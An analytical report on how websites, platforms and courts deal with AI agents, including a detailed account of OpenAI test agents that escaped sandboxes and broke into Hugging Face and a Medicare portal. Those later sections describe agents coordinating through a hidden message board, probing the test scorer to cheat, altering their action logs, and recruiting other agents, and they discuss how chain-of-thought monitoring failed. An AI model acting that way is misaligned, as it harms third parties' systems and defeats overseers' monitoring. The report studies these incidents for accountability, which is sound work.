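The warnings therefore cover only part of what monitoring involves. An agent that writes "don't do this" may have detected a problem, but it can't fine or expel the other agent. It may also have no record of the exchange the next time it runs, so it wouldn't notice a repeat offence. A farmer in Valencia who ignored a neighbour's warning could end up before the water court. Talk without penalties did help the groups in Ostrom's experiments, but their members could remember what they had agreed.

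Votes might influence agents more than warnings do. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted towards the kinds of content that attracted upvotes. However, one person can own 88 agents on Moltbook and may be able to vote with all of them.

Warnings would be more useful if someone with the power to act read them. Moltbook could, for example, hold a post for review once several agents with unrelated owners had objected to it. To test whether the warnings have any effect by themselves, researchers could hide them from a random half of the agents they address. If both halves repeated the risky instructions equally often, the warnings would not be correcting those agents.

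### Labels and proof that an account is human

In early 2026, Reddit announced a label for automated accounts and a check for suspicious ones. Developers can register permitted bots to receive the label, which reads "App". It was due to appear on profiles from 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. X already had similar tags for "good bots", according to TechSpot. Digg, a smaller rival of Reddit, had shut down its app a few weeks earlier because it couldn't control a surge of bots.

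Reddit's human verification check applies only to accounts that look "fishy", for instance because they post unusually fast. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that users would prove they are human with Face ID or a passkey on their own device, and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. People may still use AI to write posts unless a forum forbids it, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*.

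These measures would probably not have exposed the 13 Zurich accounts that survived Reddit's first bans. The researchers did not intend to register them as bots, and one comment a day is not unusually fast. If Reddit had asked for proof of a human, a researcher could have passed by unlocking a phone. The check shows that a person is present, but that person may have several accounts and may not have written the comments.

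Reddit was also considering World ID, a face-scanning system from a company run by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, favours verification that keeps a person's identity separate from their account and what they do with it. If such a system gave each person only one credential for a forum, much like the once-only identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed, the Zurich team would have needed 34 people to open 34 accounts, though those people could still have pasted in text from a model.

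Privacy is the main objection to proof of this kind. People use pseudonyms on Reddit to discuss abuse, illness or doubts about their religion. The Zurich researchers' model could guess a member's age and politics from old posts alone, and anyone who could connect those posts to a face would learn far more. According to Business Standard's *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human*, Reddit says it doesn't want to know users' real-world identities. But users have to trust both Reddit and the company that does the checking, and a face is harder to replace than a password after a leak. Wiz found 35,000 email addresses exposed on Moltbook a few days after it opened.

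Checks on a person's own device are better for privacy because the scan can stay on the phone. But to stop people from verifying a second account, somebody has to keep enough information to recognise them, even if it is only a scrambled code. A forum where people mainly fear exposure might reasonably accept a few more bots rather than have anyone keep that information.

Moltbook would need the opposite proof, that no human wrote or dictated a post. A model provider could sign the text its model produces. This would catch people who type posts themselves, but not an owner who tells the model exactly what to write.

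## Websites that identify and block visiting agents

A website that can tell what a visitor is can decide how to treat it before sending a page, whereas Reddit's moderators could act on a comment only after someone had posted it. Sites and the intermediaries that filter their traffic have several ways to identify visitors, and the oldest work only if the visitor identifies itself accurately.

### How a site recognises a visitor

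Robots.txt is a text file in which a site's owner lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. It was meant for crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, and a rule can apply to one crawler or to all of them. The travel guide in the museum example might use it to ask every crawler to avoid its editing pages and wait 30 seconds between requests. Compliance is voluntary, so a crawler that never opens the file can still download everything. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for consent and payment, argues that people are treating robots.txt as a licensing system when it is only a way to state preferences.

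According to research that *terms.txt* cites, site owners placed almost no restrictions on AI crawlers in April 2023. A year later, their restrictions covered more than 5% of the web text that the researchers examined, and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained domains.

A site has to recognise a company's software to treat it differently from other companies' software. A web request normally includes the name of the program that sent it. A site can block visitors by that name, but any program can copy it. Some companies therefore publish the network addresses that their software uses. An address is harder to fake than a name because the site sends its reply there. But a published list can't cover an agent that runs on a customer's laptop, and unrelated customers of a cloud company may share an address.

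When those clues are missing, the site or its intermediary can look at behaviour, such as how quickly the visitor moves between pages and in what order. The result is still a guess, because a person who uses software to navigate by voice might look automated.

### How a signed request works

A signature gives the site something more reliable to check. Web Bot Auth, which Meunier (2025) announced to a group of internet engineers, is a proposed standard for signing automated requests. Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, wrote the current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

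Suppose that the tour company's agent wants to read a museum's page of opening hours. The company has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. The steps below follow the explainer *Web Bot Auth*, with tiny invented numbers to show the arithmetic:

| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the key | The company puts its public key in a directory at a standard address on its own domain | The public key is 3, used with the number 33 |
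| Summarise the request | The agent's software picks parts of the request, such as the museum's web address, and reduces them to a short number | The summary is 4 |
| Sign | The software combines the summary with the private key and attaches the result to the request, along with the location of the directory | The private key is 7. Dividing 4⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, which is the signature |
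| Find the key | The museum's site, or its intermediary, fetches the public key from the directory | It finds 3 and 33 |
| Check | The site works out the summary for itself and compares it with the one it recovers from the signature | Dividing 16³ by 33 leaves 4, so they match |

If an impostor attached the same signature to a request whose summary was 5, the site would still recover 4 and reject the request. Real systems use enormous numbers, and often other formulas, so that nobody can work out the private key from the public one. If the signed parts include an expiry time, an impostor can't keep reusing an old request.

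The check proves only that someone with the tour company's private key signed the request, so an agent that passes it may still behave badly. The agent that marked eleven museums as closed could have signed every one of those edits correctly.

The signature may also identify a party other than the one the site needs to find. If an AI firm runs agents for thousands of customers and signs with its own key, the site learns which firm to contact but not which customer sent the agent. Agents on users' own computers are harder to include in this system, because the developer would have to put a private key on each machine, where someone could copy it. A new domain also costs little, so a signature from an unfamiliar one may be no better than a disposable identity.

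A companion draft, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish an agent's purpose and expected request rate alongside its keys. If a card listed one request a second and the agent sent 50, the site could slow the agent down and would know whom to contact. Wikimedia's staff had nobody to contact when their query service failed in May.

On 1 September 2026, the signing proposal was still a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The working group had planned to submit its specifications for approval by the end of April, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*.

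There is little evidence of adoption. Only one product in the AI Agent Index signed its requests at the end of 2025. Cloudflare checks signatures, and an Amazon employee helped to write the companion draft, so some large companies are evidently interested. But Sierra and Meta have their own protocol, and sites may have to support several.

### How often crawlers obey robots.txt

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested compliance by changing the file and watching what visiting bots did. One version set a 30-second delay between pages, another limited bots to certain pages, and a third disallowed most bots entirely. AI search crawlers complied less as the rules got stricter, scoring about 0.90 for the delay, 0.67 for the page limits and 0.35 for the full ban, where 1 means full compliance.

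The score for the delay probably overstates the bots' compliance, because a bot that visits once an hour meets the 30-second delay whether or not it has read the file. The researchers allowed for this by comparing each bot's behaviour with its behaviour under the ordinary file. An average for a whole category can also hide large differences between companies.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one earlier study that found moderate compliance with robots.txt among AI bots and another that found major AI crawlers generally respect it. Both could be right if the best-known companies behave better than the rest. The first study attributed some violations to bots using another bot's name, so a company can be blamed for visits it didn't make.

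These measurements predate the shopping agents that appeared in 2026 and mostly concern crawlers. An agent that opens a single page for a user may never check robots.txt, and its developer may deny that the file applies to the agent.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) accused Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, of hiding some of its visits to websites. Cloudflare examined sites that disallowed Perplexity's declared crawlers in robots.txt and also used filters to block them by name. It claimed that Perplexity kept fetching pages from those sites without identifying itself, and that it sometimes ignored robots.txt or didn't open it.

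sysdesign-wiki (2025), in a summary under the same title, gives Cloudflare's figures as 3 to 6 million undeclared requests a day and 20 to 25 million declared ones, across tens of thousands of domains. The undeclared requests would therefore be between 11% and 23% of the total. Cloudflare attributed them to Perplexity with machine learning and network signals. It then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and introduced ways to block the undeclared traffic.

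The Verge Today's *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report* quotes Perplexity as saying that its user-driven agents aren't crawlers, since they act only when someone makes a specific request and fetch only what they need to answer it. Perplexity also said that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, and that the 3 to 6 million requests were unrelated traffic.

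If the second part is right, most of Cloudflare's claim is wrong. But Perplexity said it "occasionally" used BrowserBase, so some of the requests may have been its own. BrowserBase's customer records could show how many. Signatures would help in future disputes like this only if the companies involved signed their requests.

Fetching one page to answer a question puts much less load on a site than copying the whole site, so it seems reasonable to apply different rules to the two. But that difference doesn't justify an agent withholding its name, because a site operator who knew that a request came from a user's agent could decide whether to allow it.

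Cloudflare also had a commercial interest in the dispute. A month earlier, it had begun to block AI crawlers by default and to let websites ask AI companies for payment. Sites have less reason to use such a service if crawlers can get in unnoticed. The accusation could still be right, but outsiders couldn't check Cloudflare's counts because Cloudflare held the traffic data.

### Amazon's suit over the Comet shopping agent

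Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about the Comet browser, whose assistant can sign in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon doesn't allow other companies' automated tools to shop on its site. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* dates Amazon's letter of complaint to 31 October 2025 and its lawsuit to 4 November. Amazon accused Perplexity of failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for someone and of refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

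The case initially depended on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law that prohibits unauthorised access to computers. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Comet from Amazon. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that under this ruling, an agent may break the law by entering a customer's account after the site has prohibited it, even with the customer's permission. Appeals judges suspended the order about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026).

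At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, Stockopedia reports. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided that the user was the one who entered Amazon's computers.

The court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots from the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court called the assistant a tool and concluded that Perplexity itself probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. It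 also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable.

The court's narrow ruling left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws, according to a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its customer terms of service. In September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

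Amazon then changed its complaint to rely on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The new complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable.

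The latest ruling narrowed the lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. Amazon still has to prove those claims. The August decision covered only the facts before the court at the time, so a version of the assistant that worked differently could lead to a different result.

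### Whether a customer's agent must identify itself

On 20 September, Amazon also began blocking Muse, an agent Meta had launched less than two weeks earlier. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions of use they had agreed to. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse.

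Amazon argues that companies offering to buy things for customers should operate openly and let sellers decide whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Amazon says its own tool for shopping on other sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Amazon also objects that Meta's Muse appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse can use credentials without seeing them, that it asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, and that a separate monitoring agent must approve anything it sends online.

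Perplexity told the appeals court that Comet acts no differently from a person visiting a site with a browser, as Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports. On this view, customers are already entitled to use their accounts and may choose the software they use to do so. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, along with Mozilla and others, filed a brief supporting Perplexity. Perplexity also says that Amazon objects because agents "don’t have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

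Amazon has a commercial reason to keep agents out, just as Perplexity and Meta have one to seek access. Amazon sells advertising and builds its own shopping assistants. PPC Land reports that one of these, Rufus, brought in nearly $12 billion in additional annualised sales.

Amazon's best reason for wanting agents to identify themselves is that it could trace errors to the software that caused them. When an agent uses a customer's login, Amazon knows whose account it is but may not know that software placed the order. If a faulty agent ordered the wrong size from 10,000 accounts, Amazon might think that 10,000 customers had each made a mistake. If the agent identified itself, Amazon could see that one product had caused all the errors and could contact its developer.

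However, an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, and a shop that competes with the agent's developer has a reason to block it. Developers therefore have the same reason not to identify their agents as operators have on Wikipedia. Amazon blocked Muse even though, by Amazon's account, Muse doesn't identify itself, but a smaller shop might not have been able to.

The two sides have combined the questions of whether an agent must identify itself and whether the site may then refuse it. A law could require agents to identify themselves while preventing the largest shops from refusing them merely because they compete with the shops' own agents. Someone would have to judge whether each refusal was justified, but the law would remove one of the main reasons for agents to hide.

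In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Threatening to close customers' accounts could also effectively deter them from using agents, which have no accounts of their own to lose. But many customers won't have read the conditions of use and will assume that an agent from a large company is allowed to shop where it offers to.

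### When intermediaries decide who gets in

A small museum or shop is unlikely to analyse its traffic the way Amazon can, so it may let an intermediary decide which agents to block. In the Perplexity dispute, Cloudflare detected the traffic, decided who was responsible and imposed the penalty. Cloudflare also helps write the signing standard and offers a service that lets sites charge crawlers.

Castellón's syndic also profited from the fines he imposed, but he answered to the farmers who paid them. Cloudflare answers to the website owners who use its services, while agent developers and their users have much less influence over it. Perplexity could reply in the press because it is well known, but a developer with 50 customers probably couldn't.

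Small sites still gain a lot from this arrangement. An intermediary that finds a harmful bot on one site can protect thousands of others without each one needing its own security staff. It may also be able to bargain with AI companies that would ignore a single small site, such as a museum's.

Blocking may mean that fewer people find the site. *terms.txt* reports that Cloudflare describes small sites as having to choose between allowing AI training and losing discoverability. Being easy to find may also bring fewer readers than it used to. The same paper cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 US adults, who clicked a traditional Google result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15% when none did. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference.

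Site owners disagree about whether to block or allow AI crawlers, so no single default can suit them all. In an analysis of robots.txt files, Cloudflare found that OpenAI's GPTBot was both the AI crawler that sites most often prohibited by name and the one they most often allowed.

Signatures could help small agent developers, because publishing a key is easy and lets an unknown company build a record under its own name. But intermediaries don't have to admit an agent just because it signs its requests. A developer might have to satisfy each intermediary separately, and one mistaken rejection could shut its agent out of thousands of sites. Meta is in direct talks with Amazon, but few small developers could expect the same.

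Intermediaries could reduce these problems by giving developers a reason for each block and a way to appeal to someone outside the company. They could also show site owners which visitors the default settings turn away. A museum that never changed those settings might not know that it was blocking the tour company's agent from reading its opening hours.

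## Laboratory agents found inside Hugging Face and a Medicare portal

Robots.txt files and signed requests help a website deal with agents that someone deliberately sent there. In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI's internal tests and training runs entered systems that nobody meant them to visit. OpenAI was both their operator and their model provider, so it had their instructions, written reasoning and a record of their actions. Even so, Hugging Face discovered one break-in before OpenAI did, and OpenAI took nearly three months to tell the Australian government about another.

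### How two companies investigated the same attack

The attack on Hugging Face began during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that OpenAI expected to keep it off the public internet. OpenAI had removed some of its usual safeguards because they would have hidden what the models could do. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model the company never intended to release.

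The sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software. Agents discovered they could leave each other messages there, and eventually used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, obtained internal login details and downloaded four private code repositories.

A technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows that several people had already seen parts of what was happening. The table combines that report's account with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

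| Date | Observer | What the observer saw | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Probing of the internal network, which they traced to ExploitGym and the message board | They advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Signs that an intruder had taken full control of the shared service | They rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
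| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face | A break-in by a large number of AI agents | It shut them out and published its disclosure on 16 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer | The disclosure | It asked whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | Unusual account activity in the shared service | They began to stop the test |
| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen login details in both investigations | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

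Hugging Face couldn't see the agents' instructions, but it was able to detect the attack from its own records. Its security software uses a language model to separate real warning signs from routine noise, and several signs together pointed to a break-in. The company then had AI models go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried to use commercial models for the investigation. Its requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face finished the investigation with an open model on its own computers, where no provider could block its requests.

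In its disclosure, Hugging Face correctly blamed autonomous agents but didn't know which model they ran on. It wrongly guessed that the attacker had either bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open model that had none.

On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to investigate agents that were attacking its own systems, which the company says was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Staff found Hugging Face login details among files that agents had stored in an outside account. As Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face when it asked for those details to be revoked and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face's evidence also included the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI (2026) made its role public the next day.

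If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, that alert would not have occurred, and the two companies might not have connected their investigations.

### What the agents' reasoning added

Three outside researchers later examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. Two came from METR, which measures what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

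OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most of them never used the message board. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack spread, more than 90% took part. The rate for all 1,200 was 58%, presumably because many of the others had finished before the attack began. Neither figure measures how often agents in general would join an attack, because the researchers selected records from agents that had used the board.

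The records also changed the explanation for the attacks. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers to help them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, told the magazine that the agent seemed to be mapping what it could do rather than trying to break things. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they mainly hoped to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

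The agents had a reason to look for a way round the test, because an estimated 30% to 40% of its targets can't be attacked in the way the instructions require. An agent with such a target could pass only by cheating. Hugging Face could repair its systems without knowing this, but OpenAI needed to know that its own test had encouraged the behaviour.

In their reasoning, the agents also described the attack as unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents joined anyway because they expected the results to help the other agents and were generally inclined to help them. Better instructions about what was off limits might therefore have made little difference.

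Agents on the message board developed their own rules. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's work on shared tools, although these arrangements sometimes broke down. Like Ostrom's farmers, they were regulating a resource that many of them used at once. They showed no similar care for Hugging Face's systems, which were useful to them only for information. But this is a single episode, and OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents, so the rules may have come more from that training than from any dependence on the board.

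Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing had already ruined its chance of a passing score. The threat of disqualification does little to deter an agent in that position.

Expecting a check didn't make the agents follow the rules either. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions for signs of cheating. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with this record, and about 7% of the records contained small, successful alterations. In every case the researchers saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not a person. An altered record could still mislead an investigator, so a company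 needs a copy that its agents can't access.

### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI chose much of what the researchers could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The agreed period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the data came from those dates in July. These limits excluded the warning signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that led to the discovery.

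The researchers spent six days on site and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. To check how complete their data was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. From this they estimated that their sample covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

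Reading the data was harder than obtaining it. The researchers had about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the searching to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. They estimate that the analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. A volunteer-run site would have struggled to use the same records.

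### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had given an internal agent a much more ordinary task, researching medical spending. On 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament on 23 November.

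Anyone can download data from the portal without an account, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, therefore had good reason to expect anonymous requests, and it learned of the break-in from OpenAI.

OpenAI and the Australian government at first gave different accounts of what the agent had done. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI's account in an email to Services Australia partly supports him, since the company wrote that the model had created a small test file on the server and read it back. Both sides say they have no evidence that the agent reached personal Medicare or patient records.

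OpenAI discovered the incident during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia, says that the break-in didn't come up at the meeting and that the agent also accessed three other systems.

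OpenAI notified Services Australia on 10 September by emailing a public inbox for reporting security problems. Staff checked the inbox once a day and saw the message about 36 hours after it arrived. Because the email described a "security vulnerability", they first confirmed that the flaw existed, which took until 15 September. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. The government announced the break-in on 24 September, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

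The email arrived 83 days after the break-in. The widely quoted figure of 84 seems to combine the American date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email. The public waited 97 days to learn of the break-in. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the incident, and at least 29 more passed before it sent the email. The government accounted for the last 14. Services Australia would have saved a day and a half by reading the email at once, and OpenAI would have saved about four weeks by phoning in mid-August.

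White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in early October and described new internal measures. A member of parliament asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write the email, and Kwon said he didn't think so but would check. Antena 3 reports that staff had used AI for some of the wording, though people reviewed the final version. The use of AI attracted attention, but the choice of inbox probably delayed the response more than the wording did.

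On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident but kept the findings private, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The released correspondence shows fairly clearly who told whom, but outsiders still rely mainly on statements by OpenAI and the government for what the agent did inside the portal.

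### How long the discoveries took

Other incidents besides the two break-ins came to light in 2026. OpenAI's technical report describes several, including one in May in which agents used strangers' exposed Hugging Face accounts during unrelated research. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also said that incidents involving the security company Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

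| Incident | Act | Discovery | Notice to the affected party | Publication | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of exposed Hugging Face accounts | 26 May | | | By 26 August | |
| Medicare portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI |
| Takeover of OpenAI's internal software service | 26 June | 27 June in part, 5 July in full | OpenAI was the affected party | By 26 August | OpenAI |
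| Break-in to a customer's application on the cloud service Modal | 9 July | | | By 26 August | |
| Hugging Face's production systems | 11–13 July | Week of 13 July by Hugging Face, 20 July by OpenAI | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and Irregular | | | | By 16 August | |

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role in the break-in on the day it made the connection, but took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. Services Australia did not know about the agent in the Medicare portal, so OpenAI alone could decide when to tell it. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies could choose whether to disclose such incidents.

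The kind of attack also affected who noticed it first. Hundreds of agents set off alarms as they moved through Hugging Face's internal systems, while a single agent visited a public page on the Medicare portal that accepts anonymous requests. A host is more likely to notice the first kind, so detecting quieter intrusions is left to the company whose agent was responsible. The Wikimedia Foundation, by contrast, had to search its own records for OpenAI's agents months after the traffic began.

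Most of these dates come from OpenAI or from people investigating its agents, so the table can't show whether other AI companies discover incidents sooner. It also omits undiscovered break-ins, and finding an old one would raise the average delay.

### Why complete records did not bring an early warning

OpenAI's records were far too large for people to read. If each run took one minute to review, one person would need about 1,900 years without a break to review a billion runs. Software therefore has to choose which runs people see, and even a very accurate monitor will make many mistakes at that scale. If it wrongly flagged one run in 100,000, a billion runs would produce 10,000 false alarms. At half an hour each, one person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to check them.

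OpenAI had also concentrated its most useful monitors on employees' use of coding agents and given less attention to training and testing. These monitors were software that read models' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work. This focus was understandable, since an agent with access to the company's code can do obvious damage, while an agent in a sandbox should be able to affect very little.

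Conventional security tools raised an alarm on 27 June. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue, because in a hacking test an agent that probes a network looks much like one following its instructions. They probably also assumed that the sandbox would contain any misbehaviour, although an internal team had seen evidence to the contrary a month earlier, when an agent gained forbidden internet access.

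By 5 July, OpenAI knew that something had taken control of its software service. Staff closed the flaw, reported it to the service's developer and removed the shared login that agents had been using. These steps were sensible, but staff were treating the problem as a fault in one piece of software. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand why the messages between agents mattered. On 8 July, agents found another way to exchange messages.

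The delay may have made the later attack more likely. OpenAI says the main research model was in training while the earlier message board and internet access were available. If they helped the model complete its training tasks, training could have reinforced the habit of using them. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. These two failures need different remedies. Better monitors can help with missed warnings, but the 27 June alert reached the right people two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and they decided to let the test continue.

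### What the companies changed

OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every setting where a model has access to tools. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

This last rule addresses the mistake of 27 June most directly, because staff on call now need a reason to let a test continue rather than a reason to stop it. But it also makes false alarms expensive. A team that has to halt a training run several times a week will be under pressure to declare alerts false quickly or to make the monitors less sensitive.

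OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made this claim after learning exactly what the attack looked like, so the monitoring might still miss an attack that unfolds differently.

Monitoring chains of thought also works only while models write down what they are doing. The agents in ExploitGym put a lot of effort into altering records of their actions but did little to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with full access could have read that too. A model that had learned to expect such monitoring might reveal less in its reasoning.

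The company has also restricted internet access from its research systems, isolated high-risk tests more strongly and started building tools to stop a whole category of tests at once. Hugging Face, which the agents attacked over a weekend, says it has improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Outsiders have checked the account of the attack more thoroughly than the fixes. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings. Wijk and colleagues agreed not to cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes, and they did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. OpenAI's safety committees have reviewed the changes, but the evidence that the new monitors work comes from the company.

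According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has argued that a full outside investigation should assess whether a developer's fixes address the causes of an incident, which could take weeks or months. For a quicker, narrower test, an outside team could stage harmless breaches in ordinary training runs without warning the staff on call, then publish how many the monitors caught and how long the staff took to pause each run. Repeating the test after a few months would show whether staff had started to ignore the alerts.

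### Agents that nobody meant to send

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had fewer safeguards than those customers use, and most ran on a model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its normal instructions and software for coding agents could reduce the rate of attacks on systems outside the test to below 1%. At a rate of 0.5%, about 100 of 20,000 agents would still make such an attack.

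The Medicare agent also lacked the usual safeguards, but its task was one a journalist or student might set. Nobody had asked it to find security flaws, so removing hacking tests from OpenAI's systems wouldn't have prevented this break-in. This case is therefore more relevant to ordinary shared environments, although it involved only one agent and outsiders know much less about it.

Both cases expose a gap in how hosts identify visitors. A company won't apply for bot approval or sign requests for agents it believes have no internet access. It could instead label all traffic that leaves its research systems with an address for complaints, even if it expects none to leave. Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, but that name wasn't meant to tell anyone whom to contact. A clear label might have prompted a call to OpenAI several days earlier, though it could have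 been lost when agents sent their traffic through other companies' services, as some of these did.

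## Laws that require monitoring and incident reports

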